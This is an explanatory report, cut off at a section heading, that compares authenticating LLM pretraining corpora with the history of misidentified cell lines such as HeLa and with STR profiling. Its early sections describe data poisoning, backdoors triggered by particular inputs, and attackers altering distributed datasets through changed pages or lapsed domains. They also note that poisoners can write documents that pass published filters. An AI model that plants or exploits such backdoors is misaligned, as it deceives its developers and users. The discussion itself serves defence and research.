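# Authenticating web-scale training data: what the history of contaminated cell lines teaches

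## What would it mean to authenticate a training corpus?

Authentication is a test of whether a thing matches its label and its recorded history. Cell biologists use laboratory tests to authenticate cell lines, the populations of living cells that stand in for human and animal tissue in much biomedical research. They adopted this practice after decades in which many laboratories unknowingly used cells from the wrong person, organ or species. Developers of large language models have a problem that looks similar, because they train their models on enormous bodies of text, mostly from the web, and seldom check where each document came from or whether someone altered it along the way. Machine learning has no standard equivalent of the biologists' check, and it is not obvious what one would test.

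### Cell lines and false labels

A cell line begins with tissue from one donor. Laboratory staff grow the cells in a flask, divide the culture when it fills the flask, and freeze the surplus or pass it on. Many lines can divide indefinitely. Public Health England's *The Use of Cell Cultures in Biomedical Research* lists the polio vaccine among the results of cell culture, and reports that over a third of the winners of the Nobel Prize in medicine since 1953 relied heavily on it.

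Laboratories share cell lines so that a second group can repeat an experiment on the same cells, and because starting a new line from fresh tissue is slow and often fails. Some researchers order from a culture collection, a bank that stores and distributes living material. One of the largest is ATCC, an American nonprofit founded in 1925. Others get cells from a colleague and know only the name on the tube.

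A cell line's name can be wrong because someone mislabelled a sample or picked up the wrong flask. It can also become wrong later through cross-contamination, when cells from one culture get into another. *Addressing Ancestral Underrepresentation in Oncobiology* lists aerosols, accidental contact and contaminated reagents among the routes. *Definitions*, from the International Cell Line Authentication Committee (ICLAC), an expert body that tracks these errors, explains that the culture is at first a mixture, but if the contaminating cells divide faster, they overgrow and replace the original ones. The flask still holds living, dividing cells under the old name, so the culture may look normal. *Authenticated Cell Lines*, a guide from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), warns that data from such cells can be misleading or false.

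If a mix-up happens while a laboratory is still establishing a cell line, no genuine material survives anywhere. A mix-up after the line has spread leaves some laboratories with the real cells and others with different cells under the same name. Most known cases are of the first kind. *ICLAC Has Released Version 14 of Its Misidentified Cell Line Register* (Weiskirchen, 2026) counts 608 misidentified lines, 560 of which have no known authentic stock. HeLa, a human cancer line, accounts for 145 of the 608.

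A laboratory authenticates a cell line by comparing its DNA with a sample from the donor or, if none exists, with a database of reference samples. For human cells, the usual method is the STR profile, a set of repeat counts at variable sites in the DNA. Some other methods cannot distinguish individuals, so a laboratory using them can confirm only the species. ICLAC reserves "misidentified" for lines from the wrong donor or species, and calls a line "misclassified" if it comes from the right donor but researchers attribute it to the wrong tissue or disease. A donor's liver and lung carry essentially the same DNA, so a misclassified line would still match its donor.

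### How developers build a pretraining corpus

A pretraining corpus, the text on which developers first train a language model, is too large to read carefully. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate, based on the Chinchilla language model, that a model with 500 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

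Building a training corpus starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves whatever each web server returns at that moment. Many developers instead start from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly releases new snapshots of the web. The saved pages are mostly code, so extraction software removes menus, adverts and scripts and keeps the main text. Its accuracy varies, and two programs can extract different text from the same page.

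Next, developers filter the pages, discarding those that are in the wrong language, very short or repetitive, or from blocked sites. Often they also score each page with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise the kind of text they want. Then they deduplicate, removing exact copies and usually also near-copies that share most of their word sequences. They mix what remains with other sources, such as computer code, books and encyclopaedias, in chosen proportions, and may include a favoured source several times. Finally, they cut the text into tokens and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The trained model is a file of numbers, and nobody can simply read the list of training documents back from it.

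All of these steps before training deliberately alter the text or the selection. Even a correctly handled corpus differs from the raw crawl almost everywhere, so it can only be called "unchanged" relative to a particular stage.

Many developers and researchers start from a dataset that someone else has published, and Carlini and colleagues distinguish two forms of publication. The maintainer of a distributed dataset publishes only a list of pairs (url<sub>i</sub>, c<sub>i</sub>), each consisting of a web address and some accompanying data, such as a caption. The maintainer saw the content of address i at time t<sub>i</sub>, and each user fetches it again at some later time t<sub>i</sub>′. LAION-5B, a list of five billion image addresses with captions, works this way. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy also discourage maintainers from handing out copies.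 The curator of a centralised dataset copies the content at time t<sub>i</sub> and publishes the copy, as Wikipedia and Common Crawl do with their periodic snapshots.

The list of addresses stays fixed, but the pages behind it can change. A site may close, its owner may rewrite it, or a stranger may buy the lapsed domain name and put something else there. Two teams that download the same dataset two years apart can therefore train on different material. This resembles a cell line that has become contaminated in some laboratories but not others, though Carlini and colleagues do not make this comparison.

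A snapshot removes that problem, since every user receives the same copy, but it also preserves whatever was on the page when it was copied. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within a few minutes on average, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps the vandalised version in the dataset.

### Four separate questions

To ask whether a corpus is trustworthy is to ask at least four things at once.

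One part of authenticating a corpus is establishing its provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. Biologists often store a genome as a FASTA file, a plain text format with no built-in record of where the sequence came from. *FAIR Header Reference genome* points out that people link such a file to its history through the file name or a checksum, so anyone who renames the file can break the link. The sequence may still be entirely correct, but a later user then has no way to learn which organism it belongs to or who produced it.

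Integrity is the narrower matter of whether a file is the same as it was at some earlier moment. The usual tool for checking this is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. A maintainer publishes the hash, and the user computes it again after downloading. A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not whether the change matters. For example, opening the FASTA file in a Windows text editor can add invisible line-ending characters, which change the hash completely but leave the genome as it was. Carlini and colleagues note the same weakness for images, where harmless resizing or cropping breaks the match. When they examined ten web-scale datasets, they found that very few had any such check. Six of the ten adopted one after the researchers contacted the maintainers.

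Authenticating something means checking that it matches its label. For a flask of cells labeled as a liver line, this means testing whether the DNA matches that of the line's donor. The label of a corpus is looser, a set of claims about sources, dates, languages and processing. Suppose a dataset is described as "English-language news from before 2020". If it contains an article reporting an event of 2023, the description is wrong, even if the paperwork supports it. But the absence of such an article would prove much less than a DNA match does, because a document has no mark of origin as dependable as the donor's DNA in a cell.

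The last question is quality, meaning whether the content is true, harmless, or fit for its purpose. A cell line can match its donor exactly and still carry mycoplasma, a bacterium that can multiply in a culture for a long time without showing up under routine microscopy. Even authentic lines can acquire mutations and rearranged chromosomes as laboratories keep growing them (Weiskirchen, Almeida and Chaqour, 2025, *Cell line authentication and validation is a key requirement*). The textual equivalent of an authentic but flawed cell line would be a faithful, correctly described archive of a health forum full of bad advice.

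Passing on one question is little evidence of passing on the others. A laboratory may have complete shipping records that trace a cell line back to the institute that mislabelled it. A healthy, mycoplasma-free HeLa culture labelled as another line has no quality defect but fails authentication. The vandalised Wikipedia snapshot has a known source, a matching hash and an accurate label, "Wikipedia on this date", but it contains a falsehood. A list of web addresses gives the exact origin of every item but doesn't guarantee that the item is still there.

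Hashes cause the most confusion, because a match is easily mistaken for a sign that the file is sound. If a curator computes the hash after the file is damaged, the damaged file will pass every later check. But if someone has carefully examined one copy, a matching hash extends the result to every identical copy.

Specialists in data management made similar distinctions some time ago. A contributor to a National Academies publication on data citation argued that identity, provenance and trust need separate treatment once computers have to interpret a reference. A human reader picks up all three at a glance from an ordinary citation. *Final Report Draft*, from a group at the W3C, the web's main standards body, likewise treats trust as a context-dependent judgement that people derive from provenance and other measures of quality.

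### Accident and attack

"Corruption" here means any change, accidental or deliberate, that makes a corpus differ from what its users believe it to be. ("Contamination" is the usual term in cell culture, but in machine learning it usually refers to test answers that have leaked into training data.) An extraction program that drops every minus sign corrupts a corpus by accident. Poisoning is corruption intended to change a model's behaviour, for instance by planting a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

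Random errors and deliberate poisoning can look identical in a single document, but they affect a model differently. Carlini and colleagues summarise earlier research in which large models tolerated a lot of random noise, and sometimes benefited from it, while a tiny amount of adversarial noise was enough to cause targeted mistakes. A plausible reason is that random errors push a model in many directions and partly cancel out, whereas a poisoner's documents all push it towards the same mistake.

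A test for training data also has to catch deliberate attacks. Problems with cell lines are mostly accidental, and contaminating cells still carry DNA that identifies them. Someone poisoning a corpus can study a published filter and write documents that pass it. A method that catches nearly all accidents may therefore catch few attacks, which weakens any comparison between the two fields.

### Who has connected the two fields

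The connection has so far been made mainly in biology, about biological data. Jonathan Jacobs, senior director of bioinformatics at ATCC, made the case in a talk to a meeting of culture collections, *The Importance of Data Provenance & Tracking Strains to Sequence* (2026). He starts from the fact that public genome databases seldom require depositors to document their source material, chain of custody and methods. Because those fields are optional, they are the first to go missing. In the abstract of a paper on the same theme, Jacobs argues that the resulting lack of traceability endangers reproducibility, biosecurity and the integrity of AI-driven biology. On this view, reproducibility alone is not a safeguard, because laboratories that rely on the same faulty reference can all reach the same wrong answer.

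The talk's main example is the reference strain of the bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii* that ATCC keeps as number 19606. Public databases hold nine genome assemblies for it, but ATCC has no record that any of the groups that produced them obtained the strain directly from its collection. The assembly that NCBI uses as its reference lacks a stretch of about 52,000 DNA letters, containing 74 genes, that is present in ATCC's own assembly. Jacobs warns that an assembly listed as "complete" in a database is not necessarily correct.

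The missing records do not prove that anyone sequenced the wrong organism. A group could have received the strain from another laboratory, and bacteria change in cultivation. An earlier study of the same problem, *Comparative Analysis and Data Provenance for 1,113 Bacterial Genome Assemblies*, considers such changes insufficient to explain the variation among public assemblies and urges researchers to ask about a genome's origins before they use it. ATCC also distributes the authenticated strains and data that Jacobs recommends, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the underlying complaint does not depend on ATCC, since *Toward a common standard for data and specimen provenance in life sciences* makes it about research specimens in general, whose suppliers have been free to decide how to document them.

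*Scientific slop* (Greenbaum, 2026) examines the danger in the other direction, from AI into genomics and back. It distinguishes accidental errors by AI systems, deliberate fraud, and a gradual loss of provenance until nobody can tell where a claim came from. A false link between a gene variant and a disease can enter a database, spread through citations and later reach another AI system's training data. Greenbaum presents the analysis as conceptual and does not measure how often this happens.

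This report extends Jacobs's argument from genomes to web text by analogy, and part of it transfers easily. Jacobs asks that every sequence come with a traceable physical sample, an account of how people collected and handled it, and a description of the computational methods. For a web document, the counterparts would be an archived copy of the page as the crawler received it, the date and history of the crawl, and the exact software that turned the page into training text. The physical sample is the hardest to match. ATCC can thaw a strain and sequence it again when two genome assemblies disagree, but there may be no original to check conflicting copies of a web page against unless someone archived the page before it changed.

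## How did biologists discover and measure the contamination of cell lines?

HeLa, the first human cell line, dates from 1951. For about fifteen years after that, biologists had no practical way to tell one person's cells from another's in culture, and many unknowingly worked with HeLa under other names. A geneticist came across the problem while looking for cells to use in a different project. Its extent has proved harder to measure. Published error rates range from about 2% to 100%, largely because researchers have counted different things.

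### How HeLa cells take over a culture

HeLa cells come from the cervical tumour of Henrietta Lacks, an African American patient at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. George Gey's laboratory there grew the cells, and Gey sent them to anyone who asked. Weiskirchen (2026), in *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*, describes early stocks travelling between laboratories in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper, with no standard names and no quarantine. Soon many laboratories were growing HeLa next to cultures that multiplied more slowly.

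A small mistake is enough to let HeLa into one of those cultures. Korch and Schweppe (2023), in *Institutional Best Laboratory Practices for Cell Line and Tissue Sample Authentication*, list common causes such as sharing a bottle of growth medium, reusing a pipette, or handling a fast-growing line before a slow one. Cells can also survive in airborne droplets. Stanley Gartler, the geneticist who exposed the problem, told an audience at Washington State University that a single HeLa cell could land in a dish and take it over, according to WSU News.

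The takeover follows from the growth rates. *Genotoxicity of pyrrolizidine alkaloids in metabolically inactive human cervical cancer HeLa cells* gives a doubling time of 20 hours for HeLa and 40 hours for HepG2, a human liver cancer line. If both kept growing at those rates in one flask, the ratio of HeLa cells to HepG2 cells after t hours would be

R(t) = R(0) × 2<sup>t/20 − t/40</sup> = R(0) × 2<sup>t/40</sup>

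so the ratio doubles every 40 hours. A culture that starts with 1% HeLa reaches half HeLa after about 11 days and 99% after about 22. Starting from one HeLa cell in a million, the same two points come after about 33 and 44 days. Dividing the culture into new flasks doesn't slow this down, because it removes both kinds of cell in the same proportion. Real cultures are less regular than the formula. Crowding slows growth, and a lone stray cell may go down the sink the first time someone divides the culture. But the effect is strong enough that the researchers who reported these doubling times, and who wanted to grow the two lines together, had to design their experiment so that HeLa didn't overgrow the HepG2 cells before it ended.

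Contamination is hard to see. In *Rapid detection of low‐level HeLa cell contamination in cell culture*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2018) deliberately mixed 1% HeLa into three stomach cancer lines, photographed the mixtures, and could not tell them from the pure cultures by the shape of the cells. As they kept growing the mixtures, HeLa gradually outgrew the original cells, and they warn that the original can disappear unnoticed when two cell types look alike. STR profiling, the usual DNA test for human cells, also missed HeLa at 1%. A more sensitive test, for the DNA of a papillomavirus that HeLa carries, detected it. A contaminant may therefore make up a large part of a culture before it is easy to detect.

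Biologists sometimes noticed that a culture had started growing faster, but they attributed this to transformation rather than contamination. Most normal human cells stop dividing after a limited number of generations, and a culture that seemed to escape this limit and grow indefinitely was said to have transformed. In *Isoenzyme Characterization of Animal Cell Cultures*, a 1969 study from the culture collection ATCC, Montes de Oca, Macy and Shannon tested a number of supposedly transformed cultures sent in by other laboratories. Every one they had examined by then consisted mostly or entirely of cells from another species.

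### Gartler's enzyme markers

Gartler worked at the University of Washington and wanted to study human genetics in cultured cells, so he needed lines from different people with different inherited traits. In 1965 he collected 18 lines that he took to be unique, according to the university's *Faculty spotlight* (2018).

The tests of the time could not have told him otherwise. As Gartler (1968), in *Apparent HeLa Cell Contamination of Human Heteroploid Cell Lines*, points out, biologists had several times caught mixing between species by examining chromosomes or using antibodies, but these methods were of little value for detecting one human line in another. (A heteroploid line is one with an abnormal number of chromosomes, as most permanent human lines have.)

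Gartler used enzymes that come in slightly different inherited forms. The most important was glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase, or G6PD. To find out which form a culture has, a laboratory breaks the cells open, places the extract on a starch gel and applies a voltage. Type A moves through the gel faster than type B, and a stain that reacts with the working enzyme shows how far the enzyme moved. Because the form is inherited, it depends on the donor and not on the tissue. Gartler also typed a second enzyme, phosphoglucomutase.

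All the lines had the same form of both enzymes, and for G6PD it was type A. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, type A occurs only in people of African descent, and in only about 30% of them. Yet many of the lines supposedly came from white donors. Even if all 18 donors had been of African descent, the chance that 18 independent lines would all be type A is 0.3<sup>18</sup>, or about four in ten billion.

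If all 18 lines had been type B, Gartler would have learned almost nothing, because most donors have type B. A shared trait is strong evidence of a common origin only when it is rare among independent sources. Editors of ancient texts use similar reasoning when they conclude that two manuscripts with the same odd copying error descend from one source.

The enzymes showed that the lines were not independent. Biologists had to infer that the contaminant was HeLa, but they had good reasons to. HeLa had the same enzyme types, came from an African American donor, grew fast, and was widely used in laboratories.

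Accounts differ on how many lines were involved. The University of Washington and most later histories give 18, the number in the first set, which Gartler presented at a conference in 1966 and published in 1967. The abstract of his 1968 paper in *Nature* describes a survey of 20 lines and says he had since added more from ATCC. Souren, Fusenig and colleagues (2022), in *Cell line authentication*, write that the 1968 paper exposed 19 lines as HeLa. If HeLa itself was one of the 20, that would explain the difference between 19 and 20.

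A serious alternative explanation was that cells switch to type A when they adapt to permanent life in culture, which would account for the shared enzyme without contamination. Gartler looked for such a switch in more than 100 tumours and found no sign of it. At ATCC, Montes de Oca and colleagues tested all 34 human lines in the collection and found type A in 24 and type B in 10. They took this as consistent with Gartler's interpretation, but it was also consistent with switching, because all 24 type A lines were permanent and nearly all the type B lines had a limited lifespan. The line RPMI 2650 helped distinguish the two explanations, because it may have been permanent and was still type B after more than 100 rounds of subculture.

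Better evidence came from a larger set of tumour lines. *Absence of HeLa cell contamination in 169 cell lines* (1977) reports that 169 of 192 lines grown from human tumours were type B. If long-term culture turned cells into type A, far fewer lines should have been type B. Of the 23 type A lines, three came from Black donors. According to the abstract, it was doubtful that all of the other 20 would turn out to be HeLa.

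That doubt was reasonable, because a mismatch on a single marker rules out HeLa much more firmly than a match identifies it. *Distinction of seventy-one cultured human tumor cell lines by polymorphic enzyme analysis*, for example, describes a type A line from a white donor that was not HeLa. The remedy was to use more markers. *Enzyme polymorphisms as genetic signatures in human cell cultures* (1977) combined seven enzymes to compare 27 common lines with one another, and only one of the 351 pairs was indistinguishable.

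### Nelson-Rees's chromosomes and lists

Walter Nelson-Rees, a chromosome specialist at the Naval Biosciences Laboratory in California, investigated the problem more systematically in the 1970s. He used a staining technique that gives each chromosome a pattern of light and dark bands. In many cancer cells, chromosomes have broken and rejoined abnormally, and the bands make these rearrangements recognisable. HeLa has a characteristic set of them. One rearrangement might arise twice by chance, but an unrelated tumour is very unlikely to produce the whole set.

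*HeLa cultures defined* (1976), which Nelson-Rees wrote with R. R. Flandermeyer, turned this into a definition. Whatever its name, a culture counted as HeLa if it met four conditions:

- it had type A G6PD;
- it had phosphoglucomutase type 1 at two separate genes;
- it had no Y chromosome;
- it had HeLa's set of rearranged chromosomes.

The conditions differ in how strongly they identify HeLa. A Y chromosome would show that a culture contained cells from a man, so it could not be pure HeLa. The lack of one is much weaker evidence, since about 45% of lines from male donors lose the Y in culture, according to Weiskirchen. The rearranged chromosomes were the main evidence distinguishing HeLa from other type A cells.

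The same paper cited all the earlier publications that had linked supposedly separate lines to HeLa, and named eleven more such lines. Nelson-Rees kept writing about the problem for many years, and in 1981 he published a long list of contaminated cultures in *Science*. By Weiskirchen's count, Nelson-Rees's work showed that HeLa had contaminated more than 40 supposedly unique cultures. They included KB, Chang liver and Intestine 407, which researchers were using as models of the mouth, liver and gut.

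Neither man got much thanks. According to the University of Washington, Gartler recalled that "quite a few arguments followed" his 1966 talk, and that he then spent a good deal of time checking other people's cultures for them. Nelson-Rees fared worse. *Authenticating Cells Out of Curiosity, Not Fear*, a Scientific American blog article by the science writer Kara Rogers, says that many scientists learned of their mistakes only when he singled out their papers in *Science*. Some condemned his work as unscientific, and in 1981 the journal *Nature* accused him of vigilantism. The Society for In Vitro Biology gave him a lifetime achievement award in the mid-2000s.

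Rogers argues that his approach set authentication back for a time, because scientists who felt their careers were threatened dismissed it. This is probably partly true, but Gartler had also met disbelief and resentment, even though he had started by testing lines for his own research. Anyone who announced that a popular line was false was telling colleagues that years of their work might be worthless, and a gentler manner would not have changed that.

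Experts could also disagree about what chromosomes showed. Thornley, Veale and colleagues (1988), in *Cross-contamination of human cell lines*, describe a series of lines supposedly from the oesophageal tumours of different South African patients. One member of their laboratory examined the chromosomes of two of the lines and suspected a common ancestor. Two other laboratories that routinely did such analyses gave conflicting opinions. DNA fingerprinting, an early way of comparing people's DNA, then showed that nearly all the surviving lines in the series came from a single contaminating cell type, which the investigators traced to a culture frozen in 1979. The contaminant was not HeLa, so a laboratory checking only for HeLa would have missed it.

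### Counting the affected papers

After decades of warnings, biologists had a long list of false cell lines but no good estimate of how many published papers relied on them. In *The ghosts of HeLa*, Horbach and Halffman (2017) tried to estimate that number. They included only the 451 lines in version 8 of ICLAC's register that had no known authentic stock. This made the count cleaner, because any paper using one of those lines used the wrong cells. When authentic stock of a line survives, a reader cannot easily tell whether a paper used it or the false version.

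They then searched Web of Science, a database of publications and citations, in two ways. For 255 of the lines, they found the paper that first announced the line and collected every later paper that cited it, treating a citation as a sign that the later paper had used the cells. They also searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the names of all 451 lines, together with the word "cell" or "cell line", in the 25 research fields that contained most of the first search's results.

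Both methods can pick up the wrong papers. Someone may cite a founding paper only for its technique. When Horbach and Halffman looked at the fifteen most recent papers citing the source of one group of thymus lines, thirteen had used the cells and two had cited it for the method of making them. Searching by name can also go wrong because some lines have names that are ordinary words, like WISH or OF. The researchers drew samples of 100 papers and read the abstracts and, where necessary, the full texts. They then narrowed 26 search terms that were causing errors (from "WISH" to "WISH cell", for example) and dropped 15 others. In the final samples, 6.5% of the papers did not belong, and the researchers put the upper limit for this error rate at 10%.

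The searches found 32,755 papers. Removing 10% as false positives would still leave about 29,500. The count is also too low for several reasons. It covers only lines already known to be false and uses only one spelling of each name, so a search for "Intestine 407" could miss a paper on "Int-407". Authors also often name their cells only in the methods section, which the search didn't cover. Souren and colleagues, some of whom handle manuscripts for the *International Journal of Cancer*, say that names rarely appear in the searchable fields, and they believe the 32,755 papers are a small part of the total.

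The other well-known figure from this study is half a million. The abstract gives this as the number of other papers that cite the affected ones, but the results section gives over 500,000 as the number of citations. An article that cites four affected papers contributes four citations, so the number of distinct papers must be lower, though the study doesn't establish by how much. A citation also doesn't show that one paper depends on another, because, as Horbach and Halffman acknowledge, authors sometimes cite papers to criticise them or out of habit.

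They also express both numbers as shares of the literature on cells, which they estimate at 4.5 to 5 million papers. The affected papers make up a little under 0.8%, and the potentially affected citing papers roughly 10%. The second percentage reflects the same confusion between citations and papers, so it is best read as an upper limit on the citing papers that the search could find. The first has a very broad denominator, which includes any paper in the chosen fields with a word beginning with "cell" in its title, abstract or keywords. Many of those papers would not involve a cell line, so the affected share must be higher among papers that do.

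Of the 32,755 papers, 57% appeared after the start of 2000, long after Nelson-Rees's 1981 list, and the number per year was still rising. Publishing as a whole also grew, so this doesn't show that any given paper had become more likely to use false cells. But it does show that the problem cannot be blamed only on the carelessness of an earlier generation. Countries with long experience in this kind of research were affected too. Authors in the United States contributed over 36% of the affected papers, mainly because they publish so much of the literature on cells.

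### How common are false cells in laboratories?

Counting papers shows how far known errors have spread in print. Finding out how likely a flask in a working laboratory is to hold the wrong cells requires testing samples, because recent mix-ups haven't been listed yet.

Three organisations have published results from large numbers of tests. Souren and colleagues summarise the records of DSMZ, the German national culture collection, and an early survey by the China Center for Type Culture Collection in Wuhan. *Investigation of Cross-Contamination and Misidentification of 278 Widely Used Tumor Cell Lines* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports a later survey from the Chinese centre. *Cell line authentication* (Ralston and Haskayne, 2026) gives the newest figures, from NorthGene, a British company that tests samples for paying customers.

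| Tester and period | Samples | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| DSMZ, 1990–2014 | 848 leukaemia and lymphoma lines from 290 laboratories in 23 countries | Primary sources: 15%, falling to 6%. Secondary sources: 14–18% throughout |
| Chinese centre, 2009–2013 | 380 lines from 113 sources | 25% |
| Chinese centre, 2014–2016 | 278 samples from 28 institutes in China | 46% |
| NorthGene, 2024 and 2025 | 1,328 samples of permanent human lines, in two years combined | 4.7%, then 2.4% |

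In the DSMZ records, a primary source is the investigator who created the line or a certified cell bank, and a secondary source is anyone else, such as a neighboring laboratory. The comparison between the two is the most informative in the table, because the same institution tested the same kinds of cancer line over the same years. By the end of the period, lines from secondary sources were two to three times as likely to be false as lines from primary sources. A record of where cells came from can therefore help predict, before anyone tests them, whether they are genuine.

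Averaging the rows into a single error rate would give a number with no clear meaning, because the studies differ in which cells reached the laboratory and what counted as an error. Korch and Schweppe quote such an average, 22%, from studies whose results ranged from 10% to 100%.

The overall 46% in the Chinese results depends on how many samples of each kind the institutes happened to send. Huang and colleagues found that 52 of 71 samples of lines created in China were false (73.2%), against 64 of 193 samples of lines created elsewhere (33.2%). With the same error rates, the overall figure would have been about 53% if the two groups had been the same size, and about 37% if lines created in China had made up only a tenth of the samples.

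A change in which samples are tested can also look like progress. A later survey from the Chinese centre put the rate at 24.1% in 2019 and reported signs of improvement. But Souren and colleagues point out that the improvement came mostly from a growing number of samples from companies. Among samples from Chinese hospitals, about 45% were still false. The rise from 25% to 46% between the centre's first two surveys calls for the same caution, because those surveys drew on different sets of institutes.

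The measured rate of contamination also depends on whether one counts samples or distinct lines. The 2014–2016 survey counted 278 samples, and several institutes sent in the same line. The 52 false samples of lines created in China represented only 24 different lines. Counting samples gives more weight to popular lines, which makes sense for measuring what researchers actually use. Counting each line once can give a very different result. Horbach and Halffman note that only 488 of more than 80,000 known cell lines, or 0.6%, had been reported as misidentified in 2017, although common estimates ran from a fifth to a third. Most of the 80,000 are seldom used, and few people have had reason to check them. Someone measuring corruption in a training corpus would face the same choice, since a developer may include one source several times and a count of distinct documents would hide the repetition.

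The surveys also count errors of different ages. Many of the false lines in the Chinese surveys had been wrong since their creation, and every laboratory that received them inherited the mistake. None of the false or contaminated samples that NorthGene found were on ICLAC's register, so Ralston and Haskayne think the mix-ups probably happened in the customers' own laboratories. NorthGene's figures are therefore closer to a rate of new errors than the Chinese figures are.

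NorthGene's customers are not a random sample either. Ralston and Haskayne suggest that laboratories that routinely pay for testing may be more careful than most, which would make the rate too low. Some laboratories may have sent cells because they already suspected a problem, which would make it too high. Most samples came from western Europe. The company couldn't say whether 5.5% of the samples sent for authentication in 2024 and 7% in 2025 were genuine, because they had no public reference profile. Since so much could vary from year to year, the fall from 4.7% to 2.4% is weak evidence that laboratories are improving.

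Even with identical samples, the result would depend on the test and on what the laboratory counts as an error. NorthGene classes partial matches as "inconclusive". Further analysis showed that half of these in 2024 and two thirds in 2025 were mixtures of two human lines. Counting these mixtures as errors adds 1.8 and 1.6 percentage points to the error rates. Mixtures of species are harder to detect. *A Combination of Species Identification and STR Profiling Identifies Cross-contaminated Cells*, a survey of 482 human tumour lines, found that human cultures containing some animal cells still gave the correct human STR profile. A survey that used only STR profiling would count them as clean.

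Rates for single types of cancer vary even more, partly because the samples are small. Weiskirchen cites earlier studies in which about a third of prostate lines and nearly half of thyroid lines were false. *Genetic Profiling Reveals Cross-Contamination and Misidentification* tested six widely used lines for adenoid cystic carcinoma, a rare cancer that often begins in the salivary glands, and found that none was genuine. Three were HeLa, one was a bladder cancer line, and the other two came from a mouse and a rat. The 100% rate for those six lines can't be generalized to cell culture as a whole.

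### What did two false lines cost?

In 2021, Christopher Korch and Amanda Capes-Davis estimated the cost of research on two of the lines that Gartler had exposed, HEp-2 and Intestine 407. HEp-2 was supposed to be a cancer of the larynx and Intestine 407 normal gut, but both are HeLa. Korch and Capes-Davis found 8,497 papers that used HEp-2 and 1,397 that used Intestine 407, and put the spending behind them at roughly $990 million, as Souren and colleagues report. That comes to about $100,000 per paper.

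The estimate measures money spent, and some of that money paid for results that are still useful. But it leaves out later projects that built on the papers, and it covers only two lines out of several hundred. The total for all false lines could plausibly be billions of dollars, but nobody has calculated it.

A much larger figure, $28 billion a year, often appears in the same discussions. Korch and Schweppe give it as an upper estimate of spending on all irreproducible biomedical research. The abstract of Weiskirchen's review attributes the whole sum to faulty cell stocks, but the main text says only that cell line problems are a major part of it. Because the figure covers more than misidentification, it is not an estimate of what misidentification costs.

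### Does it matter which cells they were?

Many biologists have replied that a result can be sound even if the cells were mislabeled. Gartler raised the point in 1968. Some experiments need only a human cell that grows well, and their conclusions would be the same in HeLa as in the line the researchers thought they were using. Horbach and Halffman agree that not all of the 32,755 papers they identified contain critical errors.

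While 8,497 papers used the HEp-2 line, a separate search by Philippe Gorphe found 1,036 that specifically described it as coming from the larynx. The two searches worked differently, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how often papers mentioned the supposed origin, and a paper can depend on the cells' origin without stating it. Still, many of the researchers may have wanted a convenient human cell and had no particular interest in the larynx.

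A study that used a misidentified cell line can still be partly right, depending on how far its conclusions generalise. *Crocetin protected human hepatocyte LO2 cell from TGF-β-induced oxygen stress* is a study of a compound found in saffron. It used LO2, which was supposed to be a normal liver line but is HeLa. A commentary on the paper accepts that crocetin affects cell survival as the study describes, because other research supports this. But it finds no support in the data for the conclusion that crocetin might treat liver disease, because the experiment didn't involve any liver cells.

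Mislabelling can do harm even when the true cells come from the same organ. ALVA-31, which its creators described as a new prostate cancer line, turned out to be PC-3, an older prostate cancer line. Horbach and Halffman found a study in which researchers saw an effect in ALVA-31, then repeated the experiment in other prostate lines, including PC-3, to check that the effect wasn't peculiar to one cell type. The PC-3 experiment tested the same cells again, so the matching result was no evidence about other patients' tumours.

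If a paper makes only modest claims, correcting the label may be enough, because the measurements are still valid for the cells actually used. But readers have to know about the error, and many of the people who cite these papers work in fields such as psychiatry, engineering and agricultural science, where few would think to check a register of cell lines.

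## How does a DNA profile show which cell line is in the dish?

Gartler's enzyme test could rule HeLa out, but a match proved little, because many people share the same enzyme type. Laboratories now identify human cells by STR profiling, the method forensic scientists use to identify people. It compares DNA at many sites where people differ. Cultured cells are harder to identify than people because their DNA changes as they grow, so a laboratory has to decide how close a match must be. The formula it uses to calculate the match can determine whether a contaminated culture passes.

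### From cells to a list of numbers

A short tandem repeat is a stretch of DNA in which a short sequence, usually four letters long, occurs several times in a row. At a site called D7S820, on chromosome 7, the sequence is GATA. One copy of chromosome 7 may have nine repeats there and another may have twelve. Geneticists call each version an allele and name it by its number of repeats. A person inherits one allele from each parent, so a normal cell has two different alleles at a site, or only one if both parents passed on the same number.

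The *Assay Guidance Manual*, a laboratory handbook from Eli Lilly and the US National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences, explains how to count the repeats. A technician extracts DNA from the cells and adds primers, short pieces of DNA that attach on either side of each site. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) then makes many copies of the DNA between the primers, and the more repeats a site has, the longer its copies are. One primer in each pair carries a fluorescent dye. The dye and the range of copy lengths together identify each site, so a laboratory can copy 16 to 26 sites in one tube.

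An electric field then pulls the copies through a very thin tube of gel, where short pieces travel faster than long ones, and a detector records a peak of light as the copies of each length pass. Fragments of known size in the same tube let the software measure each length to within about half a DNA letter. The software converts lengths to repeat counts by comparing the peaks with an allelic ladder, a mixture of the common alleles at every site. Some alleles include an incomplete repeat, such as 9.3, which has nine full repeats and three extra letters.

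Reading the peaks takes some judgement. PCR produces small false peaks, usually one repeat shorter than the true allele, and each laboratory sets a minimum height below which it ignores a peak. Two profiles of the same cells can also differ slightly because older equipment was less precise. HeLa has a rare allele, 13.3, at the site D13S317, and laboratories in the 1990s often recorded it as 14, probably because they couldn't resolve a difference of one DNA letter.

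A DNA profile is a short list of numbers, which a laboratory can compare with the reference profile for the line named on the flask and with every other profile in a database. The largest collection of profiles is in Cellosaurus, a public database of cell lines that can be searched with a tool called CLASTR. Searching the whole database can identify a mislabelled culture. *Innovative use of forensic STRs for authentication of human cell lines* (2025) describes how a laboratory that had stored human cell lines since 1990 thawed and profiled 91 samples. One vial labelled PC-3, a prostate cancer line, scored only 25% against the PC-3 reference but 91% against a line derived from LNCaP, a different prostate cancer line. The laboratory also stored LNCaP, and comparing the two samples directly confirmed the mix-up.

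### The thirteen sites

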